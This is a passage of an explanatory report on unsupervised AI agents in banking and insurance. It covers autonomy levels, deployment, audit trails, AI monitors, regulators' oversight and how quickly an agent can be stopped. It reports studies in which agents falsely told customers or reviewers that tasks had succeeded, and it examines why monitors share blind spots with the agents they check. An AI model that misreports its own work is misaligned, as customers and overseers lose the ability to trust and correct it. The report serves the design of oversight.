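# Unsupervised AI agents in customer-facing financial services: visibility, intervention, control and accountability

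## What customer-facing agents do and how firms supervised the same work before

A customer-facing AI agent is software that a bank, insurer or broker uses to talk to its customers and act on their accounts. When a customer reports a lost card at two in the morning, the agent may reply, freeze the card and order a replacement without any employee taking part. Until recently, contact-centre staff did this work, and financial regulation developed around firms that employed them. That regulation rests on the assumption that someone at the firm can find out what happened to a customer, can intervene while it is happening, sets the limits, and will answer for the result. With agents, that assumption is weakest when no employees are on shift.

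### What counts as an agent

An agent takes a goal, breaks it into smaller tasks, picks a tool for each one (such as a database, a payments interface or another AI model), checks the results, and changes its approach if they fall short. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses roughly this definition in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). It is workable because it is based on what the system does, regardless of what the firm calls it.

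Two older kinds of system also do customer work: scripted chatbots and assistants that draft for staff. A scripted chatbot matches the customer's words to prepared answers and follows a fixed path through them. If the customer departs from that path, the chatbot repeats itself or hands the conversation to a person. The firm can read every answer before the chatbot goes live. With a drafting assistant, often called a copilot, a language model suggests a reply or summarises a file, and an employee decides whether to use it. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US non-profit FinRegLab, explains that many financial firms first adopted generative AI in this form partly because the models made things up and gave inconsistent answers. Employees were expected to catch these mistakes.

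The important difference for supervision is where a mistake ends up. A chatbot's mistakes are in its script, where anyone can find them. An employee can catch a copilot's mistake before it takes effect, but an agent's mistake can change the customer's account without that check.

The word "agent" does not reliably distinguish these systems. Quick and colleagues found people using it for chatbots that give financial advice but cannot carry it out. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, the UK's conduct regulator), complained that firms now apply it to old rules-based workflows too. His own test is whether the system decides for itself how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person. He also separates autonomy from automation. A bank that puts a better model into an already automated loan assessment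 removes nobody from the process, whereas the supervision problem arises where a person used to do the work.

It also matters whether the agent belongs to the firm or the customer. The firm's agent runs on the firm's systems, with permissions the firm grants and can withdraw. A customer's agent comes from outside the firm, usually from a technology company, and follows the customer's instructions. The US investment platforms Robinhood and Public let customers connect such agents and trade through them, while several of the largest US banks moved in October 2026 to block them or make customers bear the risk, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. A bank can block a customer's agent or limit what it can access, but the bank did not build the agent and does not direct it. How a firm supervises those who act for it is therefore a question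 about the firm's own agent.

### Five levels of autonomy

Mills sorts uses of AI by the role they leave for a person, drawing on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng and colleagues (2025). The scale has five levels, each named after that role. The examples below adapt his to one customer whose savings sit in a low-interest account.

| Level | The person is | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The customer asks about the account's terms and the AI explains them. |
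| 2 | Collaborator | The customer and the AI compare savings accounts together, with the customer refining the search. |
| 3 | Consultant | The AI builds a plan for switching and asks for the customer's preferences. |
| 4 | Approver | The AI prepares the transfer and a person authorises it. |
| 5 | Observer | The AI moves money within limits agreed beforehand and logs each move for later review. |

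Mills expects firms to automate routine, reversible work from end to end but to keep a person's approval for disputed transactions, suspected fraud and difficult complaints, so some services would stay below the top level. He thinks people remain responsible at the upper levels, because the UK rules that make named senior managers answerable for their areas still apply, but he expects accountability to become harder to trace.

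An agent is unsupervised when no person approves or watches its individual actions as they happen. It may still have limits, logs and a next-day review. Level 5 agents are unsupervised by design, while at Levels 1 to 3 a person still takes the action or steers it.

At level 4, the person who approves the agent's actions can be an employee or a customer. In Mills's risk and compliance examples it is an employee, such as an analyst who approves a suspicious activity report that the AI has drafted. In his front-office examples it is the customer, who authorises each step of a savings switch. A customer who taps "confirm" has approved the transfer, so strictly speaking it is not unsupervised. But the customer can only judge whether the transfer matches the request, not whether the agent has applied the right fee or overlooked a better account, and nobody at the bank has checked it. A level 4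 agent can therefore have every action approved without anyone at the firm supervising it while it works.

One of Mills's level 5 examples comes closest to the old contact centre. The AI chooses how to resolve a customer's request and handles it from start to finish. Staff see only the quality checks and complaints afterwards.

### How far deployment has gone

The best single set of figures comes from the Cambridge survey of 352 financial firms, which ran from October 2025 to January 2026. Of these firms, 52% reported active adoption of agentic AI, with 29% running pilots and 23% at the stages the survey calls scaling or transforming. Adoption was higher among newer financial technology companies (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%), but nearly all of the difference was in pilots. Past the pilot stage, the figures were 25% and 23%.

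Firms volunteered for the survey and assessed themselves, and over a third of them had fewer than 50 employees. More importantly, the 52% covers agents anywhere in the business, including software engineering and back-office processing. In customer support, 74% of firms had AI at pilot stage or beyond and about 27% had deployed it fully, but those figures include ordinary chatbots and copilots. The survey therefore doesn't show what share of firms let an agent act for customers. A firm with such an agent past the pilot stage should be among the 23%, so that figure is a rough upper limit for the start of 2026. A survey by the chipmaker NVIDIA, cited in the Cambridge report, found that 21% of financial institutions had agents in production, again across all functions.

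Later evidence supports this. TechCentral (2026) reported that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed customer service among the existing uses of agents in a June 2026 report. A month later, Mills judged that most firms' first deployments had kept people as operators or collaborators, and that more autonomous uses were in pilots or just starting to roll out.

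It is easier to find named firms announcing agents than to find agents that take actions for customers. In December 2025 three British banks, NatWest, Lloyds and Starling, described agents they planned to offer customers in the new year. Lloyds already had 7,000 employees testing one. Bloomberg's *Lloyds Tasks 7,000 Staffers With Testing Out AI Assistant* (2025) describes a tool that can take a request about a payment, break it down, plan the steps and execute the transaction. Lloyds then set a full customer rollout as a milestone for 2026, according to Financial IT's *Lloyds Banking Group Expects Over £100 Million in Value from Next-Generation AI*. NatWest Group said in February 2026 that 25,000 customers would have an "agentic financial assistant" by the end of March, but it described a system that answers questions about recent spending. A version that would let customers report and resolve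 fraud by conversation was still to come.

Like NatWest, the Bank of Cyprus uses the word "agentic" loosely. When it launched its assistant DANAI in November 2026, an executive placed the bank "among the pioneers" of agentic AI. According to Cyprus Mail's *Bank of Cyprus launches island’s first AI banking assistant* (2026), DANAI answers common banking questions in Greek and English around the clock, which makes it a level 1 system.

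Starling Bank went further with an opt-in assistant for personal customers, announced on 20 March 2026 in *Starling launches UK’s first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026). It sets up savings goals, opens "Spaces" (separate pots within an account), arranges automatic transfers into them and organises bill payments. A version for businesses followed in August. Starling Bank's *Starling launches agentic AI assistant for business* (2026) gives the example command "Put 20% of last month's earnings aside for VAT", for which the assistant works out the sum from the account history and moves it. Use has been modest so far. In TechRadar's *We’ve removed the biggest barrier to customer AI adoption*, Starling's deputy chief information officer answered "Not yet" when asked whether adoption was as strong as it could be, and added that older customers and people new to the bank had taken to the assistant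 most.

Revolut (2026) began rolling out a comparable assistant in the UK on 9 April. It can freeze a lost card, change card controls and buy a mobile data plan for a trip. Other banks buy such assistants from suppliers. Backbase, a Dutch supplier of banking software, says that its agents are in production at more than ten banks, where they typically do jobs such as blocking and replacing cards. The Paypers' *Backbase rolls out Conversational Banking* reports 22 million customer interactions at one of South Africa's four largest banks, and a rise from 20% to 70% in the share that customers complete without staff. These figures come from Backbase itself, and an interaction may be as simple as a question about a balance.

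Most of these live systems act on one customer request at a time. Whether they are level 4 or level 5 depends on whether a person approves the action before it happens, which firms tend not to specify. With the VAT command, the customer sets the goal and the agent sets the amount, so a person has approved the action only if the customer sees the amount and agrees to it before the money moves. Starling did not specify in either announcement whether this happens. Backbase requires explicit confirmation from the customer for "consequential" requests, which leaves open what happens with other requests. The banks that buy the system decide where an employee must approve.

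The actions are mostly the sort Mills expected firms to automate first. A customer can unfreeze a card or move money back out of a pot. JPMorgan Chase's Smart Cash comes closest to an agent that manages money by itself. It forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to wherever they earn most. The bank had started only a targeted pilot by October 2026, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts*.

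The stockbroker Charles Schwab has launched an in-house assistant called Charley, and the British credit broker ClearScore has taken its first credit card applications through an AI assistant. According to The Paypers' *ClearScore brings credit broking to Caisey AI*, ClearScore's assistant guides the customer and opens the application but cannot skip the regulatory checkpoints, and the lender's own systems still make the credit decision. The first applications came in a private test, with a wider release in stages over December 2026 and January 2027.

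There is less evidence on insurers. In the Cambridge survey, 82 firms had AI of any kind in claims management at pilot stage or beyond, compared with 252 in customer support. Part of the gap exists because the sample includes firms, such as payments companies, that have no claims to manage. Slow deployment probably contributes too. Among the AI suppliers that told the Cambridge researchers their deployments take more than a year, most served insurers or offered specialised products for heavily regulated sectors.

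Unsupervised agents with wide powers over customers' accounts were still uncommon in late 2026, at least in public. The software to build them is on sale, and the main limit on their use is how much authority each firm decides to grant them.

### How a contact centre supervises people

The Financial Stability Board has suggested that firms could adapt their personnel controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees", as TechCentral reported. That makes it worth setting out what the controls on real employees are. (Contact centres call their staff "agents" too. They are call handlers here, to keep the two apart.)

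Supervision begins before the first call. A new handler trains for some weeks, listens in on colleagues, and takes live calls only after passing an assessment. Handlers use scripts where exact wording matters, such as in identity checks and risk warnings. They also learn what the scripts are for, and rely on that understanding when no script fits a caller's situation.

The firm also limits what a handler may do. The handler's login allows some changes and blocks others, and a written mandate adds further limits. For example, a handler might be free to refund a charge of up to £50 but have to ask a team leader about anything larger. The software enforces some of these limits, but for the rest the firm relies on handlers to remember them and to follow them because they want to keep their jobs.

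During the shift, a team leader supervises perhaps fifteen handlers. The leader's screen shows who is on a call and for how long. A forty-minute call, a raised hand or a raised voice draws the leader's attention. The leader can listen in, coach the handler without the customer hearing, or take over the call.

If a caller reports a fraud, a death in the family or serious money trouble, or wants to complain, the handler passes the case to a specialist team. Many people in serious money trouble never mention it, so the handler has to notice it.

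The slower checks come afterwards. The firm records calls, and a quality team scores a small sample against a checklist. A handler who scores badly gets coaching and closer sampling, and may eventually be taken off the phones. Finally, the firm sorts complaints by cause. A cluster about one charge suggests that a script or rule is wrong, even if every handler followed it. This check can take weeks, but it finds faults in the firm's instructions that a checklist based on them would miss.

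All of this supervision depends on the firm being able to observe the work. Nobody at the firm hears every call, but anyone with the authority can listen to any of them. A small sample can show a lot about how someone works because people repeat their habits, so someone who rushes the risk warning on one call will probably rush it on others.

Supervision of human handlers also relies on someone being able to step in. A phone call moves at the speed of speech, so a team leader has minutes to notice a problem and reach the desk before the handler changes anything. A handler can also take only a few dozen calls a day, which limits the harm a bad one can do.

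It also assumes that staff understand their limits and obey them. A handler told not to discuss investments knows roughly why the rule exists and can apply it to questions its author never thought of. Staff can also object. If a new instruction produces an absurd result, somebody will usually ask the team leader whether it was intended.

None of this made the old model reliable. For years, trained staff at British banks, supervised by team leaders, sold payment protection insurance to customers who could never have claimed on it. Sales targets encouraged them to do so. A fair comparison is between agents and human staff whose supervision was always partial and depended a good deal on people getting tired, asking questions and working slowly.

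### An overnight case

Suppose a retail bank runs a level 5 agent from 22:00 to 06:00. The agent handles 20,000 conversations, and in 5,000 of them it changes an address, a payment date, a card limit or a standing order on the customer's account. It works within permissions the bank has set and keeps logs that staff can read in the morning. No one approves or watches the individual changes.

That evening the bank loaded a faulty update to one of the rules the agent follows. The fault affects only certain accounts, so 98% of the changes are correct. By morning, the other 2% have affected 100 customers.

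The figures are invented, but they are not excessive compared with the 22 million interactions The Paypers reported for one South African bank. Spread evenly over the night, they amount to about 42 new conversations and ten account changes a minute, with a wrong change roughly every five minutes. Errors are rare relative to all conversations, at one in 200.

If people handled the same night's 20,000 conversations at six minutes each, the work would take 2,000 hours. That would require 250 handlers on eight-hour shifts, and more in practice, because this assumes no breaks or quiet spells. With one team leader for every fifteen handlers, the bank would also need about 17 team leaders.

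The same faulty rule would do harm there too. Each handler would make about 20 changes in the night, and if everyone applied the rule exactly as written, most handlers would never meet the fault and none would see a pattern. But each team would make around six of the wrong changes, and some of those would look odd to the person making them. A team leader who was asked the same question about them twice before midnight might well call whoever wrote the update. In the agent's case, all 100 wrong changes are already in customers' accounts when the day staff log on at 06:00.

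## Visibility: what a firm and its regulator can see of an agent's work

The day staff who log on at 06:00 have a complete log of the night and can open any of the 20,000 conversations or look up any of the 5,000 account changes. But they cannot tell from the log alone that 100 of those changes are wrong, and if a customer rang to ask why the agent had moved a payment date, they might struggle to answer.

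Visibility here means the ability of a firm and its regulator to find out what an agent does for customers. It requires a record of what happened, a way to reconstruct why the agent acted as it did, and a way to notice a problem before most of the harm is done. Contact centres usually had all three, since a team leader who listened in on a call could question the handler about it straight afterwards. With an agent, the record is far better, but reconstructing why it acted and noticing problems early can both become harder.

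### What an audit trail has to contain

A call recording captures what a handler said but not which screens the handler looked at. Software can keep a timestamped record of every message, database query and account change at little cost. An agent's audit trail is the stored record from which someone can later reconstruct its inputs, steps, tool use and results.

The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from June, suggests recording an agent's reasoning for each decision, the data and tools it used, and the final outcome, including what the agent counted as success. It also suggests giving each agent its own identifier and watching for agents that open more customer records than a task requires. These practices are not binding, and the FSB presents them as options for firms to choose from.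 JPMorgan Chase made a related request to the FSB that firms be able to distinguish an agent's actions from those of employees and ordinary software. If all three change accounts through the same system login, a log of the changes won't show which one made each change.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, adds the model version, any approvals and the circumstances in which the agent was working. Version details are useful when something goes wrong. In the overnight case, if the log shows which version of which rule the agent applied to each change, staff who suspect the evening's update can find every change made under it with a single search. Without that detail, they have to check all 5,000 changes, which takes 500 hours at six minutes each.

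The trail must also record both what the agent did and what it told the customer, because these can differ. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) describes tests of agents against banking conduct rules, in which two AI models compared the agents' messages with their actions across about 3,100 episodes. In the typical mismatch, a customer asked for a credit withdrawal after the deadline and the agent processed it. When the customer then asked for an exception, the agent replied that the period had expired. The customer's follow-up came from a script that assumed a refusal, which may have prompted the false answer. A reviewer who read only the transcript would still have concluded that the agent had refused the request and followed the rule.

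In those tests, a simple check found the opposite mistake, claiming to have done something that never happened, in only 0.1% of episodes. It was much more common in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), which covers 9,876 runs of simulated customer service for airlines, retailers and telecoms companies. In the settings where only the agent could act on the system, the agent reported success in 44% to 52% of all failures. The two results are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of all episodes, the second is a share of failures, and the tasks differ. In a setting where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, the share of failures reported as successes fell to 3%. A bank can build in a similar check by comparing what its agent says with what the account system shows.

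The bank may be unable to get some of the evidence. Jenkins and colleagues point out that one agent may combine a model, a search system and tools from several companies, each of which may hold its own logs. A bank that wants those logs after an incident needs a contract that entitles it to them.

Complete logs also create a privacy problem. Customers tell their banks about debts, illness and divorce, and a full audit trail keeps all of it. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered trails, with access based on role and different retention periods for routine conversations and for evidence. In a bank, staff who check payment dates might see the request, the rule and the change, while only an investigator could open the whole conversation. That seems a sensible compromise, although fewer people will come across problems by accident.

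### Why a full log may not explain an action

One difficulty is that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The final message to the customer may read well even though the agent retrieved the wrong customer's tariff forty steps earlier. The mistake is in the log, but somebody has to search through the steps to find it.

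Agents built on language models do not always treat like cases alike. The FSB warns that a small change in wording can significantly change a model's output, so two customers with the same problem may get different answers because they described it differently. Even identical requests can get different answers. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, ran 32 invented financial cases 30 times each through a commercial model, which departed from its usual verdict only once in 960 runs. That is very consistent, but the one departure turned a clear credit approval into a referral for further review, which the model justified by pointing to a single missed payment. A reviewer who opened only that file would have found a defensible decision, and would have had to compare it with similar files to see the inconsistency.

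When an agent explains an action, the model generates text that may describe a sensible route to the decision but not the one the system took. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, one model designed to reason at length before answering falsely reported success in 79% of its failures on the main benchmark. Its written reasoning tended to justify the claim that the task was complete when the model could have checked. Han defines a record's value as an explanation as the share of the important steps it covers multiplied by how faithfully it reflects the real process. By this formula, if the faithfulness is zero, storing more of the agent's reasoning adds no explanatory value.

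Human employees also rationalise, but a manager who questions one has a lifetime's experience of how people think and what they leave out. The FSB seems to have reconsidered applying that experience to software. Its final guidance, published on 15 October, dropped the "synthetic employees" idea, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB instead warned that agents "do not reason like humans and may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways."

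Finally, an agent that acted in March may have changed by September. According to the final guidance, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. The bank controls those changes, but usually not the underlying model. Han tested the effect of a supplier's updates by giving the same 32 cases and the same instructions to four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus model, spread over 185 days. The first two releases gave the same verdicts. The third and fourth each agreed with those verdicts in 29 of the 32 cases, but the cases that changed were different in each release. Every change was towards caution, for example from "buy" to "hold".

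Thirty-two invented cases cannot show how often this happens in a bank. Han compared releases with different dates and did not find a supplier secretly altering a fixed version. A bank can often stay on one release for a while, but not indefinitely if the supplier withdraws it. The bank may also lose other means of repeating a decision. For example, the newest model Han tested rejected the setting that engineers use to make a model's output less random.

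### The Verifiability Gap

Han calls the resulting problem the Verifiability Gap. For a single decision, the gap is the evidence a firm needs to justify what an agent did minus the evidence it has kept, or zero if it has kept enough. The firm needs more evidence when the agent has more authority, and the amount also depends on who is asking, what standard of proof they apply and how long after the decision they ask.

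A firm can verify a decision by explaining it faithfully or by reproducing it, which means rerunning the process with the original data, rules and software. If a bank can do neither for a loan it refused, the refusal may still have been correct.

Suppose an agent only summarises loan files. It turns a forty-page application into one page, and a loan officer reads that page and refuses the loan. If the applicant asks for the reasons six months later, the officer's note gives them, and the original file is there to check them against. It hardly matters whether the supplier has since replaced the model, because the officer made the decision.

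However, if the summary left out the applicant's second income and the officer never opened the full file, the officer's note will be honest but based on incomplete information. Han describes the same danger in chains of agents, where one gathers the data, another assesses the risk and a last one decides. If each sees only the output of the one before, no later agent can recover what an earlier one left out. The same is true when a person makes the final decision. So the bank should keep the summary exactly as the officer saw it, alongside the file, which is still a modest burden.

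If the same agent refuses the loan itself, there is no officer's note. The bank has to show the applicant's data on that day, the lending policy and cut-offs that applied, what the credit bureau and other outside services returned, what each agent passed to the next, and which model produced the result. If any of these has changed and the bank kept no copy, rerunning the decision may give a different answer.

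Han demonstrated this with real credit data and a conventional scoring model, which is much simpler than an agent and always gives the same score for the same inputs. Han trained the model, then retrained it on more data, as a bank does in a routine refresh. The two versions ranked applicants equally well overall, but 23 of 1,937 decisions changed. One applicant scored 0.5580 under the old version, just over the 0.55 cut-off for refusal. The new version gave 0.5488, which meant referral for further review.

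A bank that had kept only the new version could not reproduce that refusal, and any explanation the new version produced would describe a referral. The old version returned the original refusal every time. Han also used it to test the stated reasons by changing three of the applicant's details one at a time. Each change turned the refusal into a referral, as expected if those reasons were correct.

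A rule that every automated decision must be reproducible would hold software to a standard that people never met. No bank could rerun a human underwriter, and regulators accepted notes made at the time and, if necessary, questioned the person who wrote them. Han's definition does not always require a rerun, since the standard of proof determines whether a decision needs an explanation, a rerun or both. But the experiments measure only reproducibility, so they do not show how far a good explanation could make up for a lack of it.

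An auditor also cannot tell from repeatability alone whether an agent's decisions are sound. In another of Han's tests, a small language model with its randomness turned off gave exactly the same answers to 32 real loan applications every time, but it approved all of them, including 12 that the original scoring model had refused.

The argument is most convincing as a guide to which work a firm should hand over to an agent. Much of the overnight agent's work leaves almost no gap. Anyone can check an address change against the address the customer gave, without knowing how the agent got there. A gap appears when the agent exercises judgement, such as when it turns down a refund or decides that a caller isn't in financial difficulty. Han says firms can close it by keeping better records of the steps, preserving the model and its settings, or reducing the agent's authority. A bank that rents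 its model may be unable to preserve it, and then has to delegate less or run a model on its own systems.

### Finding 100 errors in 20,000 conversations

The discussion so far has covered what staff can learn about a conversation once they have a reason to look at it, but on the morning after the faulty update, nobody has a reason to look yet.

Contact centres check a sample of conversations. Suppose the bank's quality team reads a random 1% of the night's conversations, which is 200 of them. On average, the sample would contain one of the 100 errors. But each faulty conversation has a 99% chance of being left out, so the chance that the sample misses all 100 is about 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The chance that it includes two or more, enough to suggest a pattern, is only about a quarter.

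The team can find more errors in the same 20 hours of reading if it samples more selectively. All the errors are in the 5,000 conversations where the agent changed an account. If the team draws its 200 from those, it finds four errors on average and has a less than 2% chance of finding none. But to sample this way, the bank has to know in advance where harm is likely. This sample would miss any customer whom the agent wrongly talked out of making a complaint, because that conversation changed nothing on the account.

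The bank could instead use an AI monitor, a separate AI system that reads all 20,000 conversations and alerts staff to suspicious ones. Suppose it catches 90% of the 100 errors and wrongly flags 2% of the 19,900 sound conversations. Staff then receive 90 correct alerts and 398 false ones, so fewer than one in five is real. At six minutes each, reviewing all 488 takes about 49 hours, or six people for a full shift.

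| Method | Conversations people read | Hours of reading | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all conversations | 200 | 20 | 1 on average; none on 37% of such nights |
| Random sample of account changes | 200 | 20 | 4 on average; none on under 2% of such nights |
| AI monitor that catches 90% of errors | 488 | 49 | 90 |
| AI monitor that catches 20% of errors | 418 | 42 | 20 |

False alerts outnumber real ones because errors are rare. There are 199 sound conversations for every faulty one, and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. On a night with no errors, it would still raise 400 alerts. A manager watching only the total would see it go from 400 to 488 and might put the difference down to a busy night.

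Reading every alert would take 49 hours, but the bank doesn't have to read them all to discover the fault. One person on the night shift, reading ten alerts an hour, would find a second real error after about 65 minutes on average, and two wrong payment dates with the same cause should be enough to raise suspicion. The bank could then use the audit trail to find the other affected customers, including the ten the monitor missed. Grouping the alerts by the rule the agent applied would speed this up, since the real errors would appear together while the false alerts would probably be scattered. Finding the fault this way doesn't establish that the bank could stop the agent at that point.

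If the bank doesn't read the alerts until morning, it gets the same information, but only after the last wrong change has gone through. The monitor is therefore less useful than the 90% figure suggests unless someone is on duty to read the alerts.

### Who checks the monitor?

In its draft, the FSB supports using one AI system to check another, which it calls "AI-in-the-loop", and expects firms to need this as their uses of AI multiply. An article in The Asian Banker reports that the FSB accepts in the draft that people cannot watch every step in real time and that another agent may have to help in some cases. The article also says that some securities regulators are experimenting with the technique, under the name "AI as a judge". The FSB insists that the firm and its people remain accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring.

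In practice the monitor is often a language model with a list of things to look for. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer-support agent checked by language-model judges, each of which gives a yes-or-no verdict. One judge flags unsupported statements and broken rules. Another checks whether the reply dealt with what the customer needed, and marks it down if the agent ignored a request for a human or failed to acknowledge that the customer was upset. An agent that does well in these tests then goes to human reviewers, who read real conversations and accept it if fewer than 5% of the segments they review contain a critical error.

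That may be a reasonable test of general quality, but the overnight agent would pass it easily because only 0.5% of its conversations contain an error. A threshold for average performance is a poor way to find a rare fault that always harms customers in the same way.

The assumption that a monitor catches 90% of errors may also be too high. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compares a language-model judge with human reviewers on agents carrying out transactions in live use, and reports that the judge catches one in five defects. It distinguishes defects visible within a single exchange from those that depend on several, which matters when customers explain their situation bit by bit. At that detection rate, the overnight bank gets 418 alerts, of which 20 are real. A lone reviewer would need about two hours to reach the first real error and four to reach the second.

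Measurements from banks themselves are harder to find. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, NatWest researchers Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026) evaluate an agent that talks to customers reporting fraud, scams or disputed payments and sends each case to the right specialist team. They report a 30.6% increase in classification accuracy on historical cases and good reviews from the bank's own experts. They used a synthetic agent to run the evaluation at scale. The results are useful evidence of how well the agent sorts cases, but they don't measure how quickly anyone would notice if the agent began sending fraud victims to the wrong team.

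A more basic objection is that the agent and its monitor may share blind spots. If both run on the same model, they may misread the same sentence in the same way. The problem is simpler in the overnight case, where one faulty rule causes all 100 errors. If the bank gives the monitor that rule as its reference, the monitor will pass them all. The 90% figure is probably the wrong way to think about this kind of fault, because the monitor will catch either nearly all the errors or nearly none, depending on whether it recognises the mistake.

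Using a different model for the monitor than for the agent should reduce shared misreadings, although models trained on similar text may still have some in common. *The Harness Is the Model* used two judges from different model families for this reason, and *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* repeated its judging with three other models, two of them from other suppliers. A different model does not help with an error in a rule that both the agent and the monitor follow. To catch that, the monitor needs a separate source to check against, such as the product terms that the customer agreed to.

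A bank can also check the agent with fixed rules, which need no language model. If the customer asked for the 15th and the account shows the 25th, a few lines of code can raise an alert. These checks compare results, so they avoid a language-model judge's lapses, but they cannot detect a misleading tone. They also cannot show where the agent's behaviour went wrong, as *Catching One in Five* observes of a similar method. Small statistical classifiers, trained to spot particular failures, fall between fixed rules and language-model judges. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, they found four to eight times as many false reports of success as the best language-model judge did for the same amount of human review, and ran 3,300 times faster.

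To find out what its monitor misses, the bank can have staff write conversations with known errors, mix them in with the real ones and count how many the monitor flags. If it catches one in five of the planted errors, and reviewers confirm 20 real errors among the conversations it flagged overnight, the best estimate is that there were about 100. *Catching One in Five* argues that a firm should use a known miss rate to correct the quality figure it reports, not just print the rate beside it. The method's weakness is that staff can only plant errors they have thought of.

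People still have to read some conversations that the monitor passed. The blind human check in *The Harness Is the Model* covered 50 episodes that at least one of the two judges had flagged and 50 that neither had. A bank that reviews only alerts can find false alarms but not missed errors. How much it learns from unflagged conversations depends on how many errors the monitor misses. If the monitor misses all 100 errors, a random sample of 200 unflagged conversations has about a 64% chance of containing at least one. If it misses only ten, the chance is about 10%, so sampling is more useful for detecting a useless monitor than for improving a good one.

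### What the regulator can see

The FCA sees less than the bank does, and sees it later. According to Mills, firms currently work out what the rules require, gather evidence, send in reports and answer follow-up questions. FCA staff periodically compare this material with what they expect, mostly one firm at a time, and decide whether to look further. A fault that affected 100 customers at one bank on one night might reach them months later as a few complaints in a total, or not at all.

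For a fault of that size this may be acceptable, since the bank itself should find and fix it. Mills is more worried about faults that no single firm can recognise. If a supplier's update causes the same mistake for ten customers at each of thirty banks, and one in five complains, each bank receives two complaints, which is not unusual. Someone who could see the complaints at all thirty banks would find sixty about the same mistake.

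Mills proposes an Agentic Supervisory Model, his term for a way for the regulator to oversee firms, not for firms to supervise their own agents. AI agents would speed up the FCA's existing work by sorting what firms send in, testing the evidence against the FCA's expectations, drafting requests for information and tracking open issues. New tools would also monitor complaints, prices and customer outcomes across firms in near real time, and look for risks that arise because many firms depend on the same model or data provider.

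He would limit the FCA's agents to level 4 on his five-level scale, where they prepare actions for a member of staff to approve. People would make all decisions about intervention and enforcement. The FCA would also have to hold its AI to the standards it expects of firms, including the ability to explain and audit what that AI does.

All of this depends on data that firms do not routinely supply today. Mills wants them to move from periodic reports towards continuous, machine-readable feeds triggered by events. Agreeing on what the data mean is likely to be the difficult part. If one bank records a wrong payment date as a service complaint and another as a payments error, software that compares the two will miss the connection. Mills recommends a detailed study of this before the FCA's agents communicate widely with firms' agents, and says that such communication may have to begin case by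 case. It would also need agreed ways for agents to prove their identity and permissions, and for either side to refer a problem to a person. Large firms could probably join sooner than smaller ones, which might need simpler connections and more time.

Seeing more also has drawbacks. If the FCA receives daily figures, it will see many small deviations that it used to miss, and it will have to decide which matter. Mills is concerned that badly chosen thresholds could discourage firms from innovating. The FCA could also face the overnight bank's problem on a larger scale, where even a low rate of false alarms produces more alerts than its staff can read.

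The FCA also could not learn from outcome data why an agent had acted. It would still need firms' audit trails and a way to interpret them. Through Project Noor, the Bank for International Settlements, the FCA and the authorities in Hong Kong and Saudi Arabia aim to give regulators a tool for this. The FSB describes a planned prototype that would turn a model's logic into plain language and pictures, so that a regulator can see which factors influenced a decision and how easily the decision would have changed. This suits a credit score with five inputs, but it would be much harder to do for an agent that takes hundreds of steps and calls on other companies' systems.

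Mills made his proposal as a recommendation in July 2026 and left the decision to the FCA's board and executives. Even a full version would depend on what firms detect. If the monitor passes a wrong payment date, the quality team never samples it and the customer doesn't notice, it will appear in the bank's data feed as a successful change.

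## Real-time intervention: whether anyone can stop an agent in time

Shortly after 23:00, the night-shift reviewer opens a second conversation in which the agent has set a wrong payment date. By then the agent has set wrong dates for about 13 customers. The reviewer now suspects a fault but may have no switch to turn the agent off, or no permission to use it, and the manager who could give permission is probably asleep.

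Intervention means anything a firm does to keep an agent's mistake from harming customers, whether before, during or after the mistake. A bank prevents an action when its payments system blocks any transfer over a set limit. If an agent is wrongly changing customers' payment dates overnight, the bank can interrupt it partway through, which spares the customers it has not yet reached. Staff can also reverse the changes by restoring the right dates the next morning. Prevention only works against mistakes that somebody foresaw. Interruption depends on someone noticing in time, and reversal depends on whether staff can undo the action and find everyone it affected.

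### How harm grows with delay

For a fault that spoils a steady share of an agent's actions, the number of customers affected is roughly:

customers affected = actions per hour × share wrong × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Time to detect is the period from the first wrong action until someone recognises the fault. Time to decide is the period from then until a person with authority orders a stop. Time to stop is the period from that order until it takes effect, including the time to clear any actions already in the queue.

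The overnight agent makes 625 account changes an hour. At a 2% error rate, the fault affects 12.5 customers an hour, or 100 by the time the day staff arrive. If the bank can detect the fault, assess it and stop the agent within an hour, the fault affects about 12 customers.

Now suppose the update broke every payment-date change, not just those on certain accounts, and that payment-date changes make up a fifth of the night's account changes. The agent then makes 125 wrong changes an hour.

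| Agent stopped after | Customers affected, 2% of changes wrong | Customers affected, every payment date wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 12 | 125 |
| 4 hours | 50 | 500 |
| 8 hours | 100 | 1,000 |

The broader fault is also easier to find. A reviewer who opens ten account changes an hour at random would need five hours, on average, to find one of the rare errors, because only one change in 50 has one. By then the fault would have affected about 62 customers. The broader fault harms customers ten times as fast, but it makes one change in five wrong, so the reviewer would find an error in half an hour on average, after about the same number of customers had been affected.

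The difference comes after detection. Each hour that the bank then spends on deciding and stopping costs 12.5 customers with the rare fault and 125 with the broad one. Quick decisions therefore matter most for broad faults, while for rare ones the bank gains more from better detection. (These are averages. On about one night in five, the reviewer would open 80 changes without meeting a rare error at all.)

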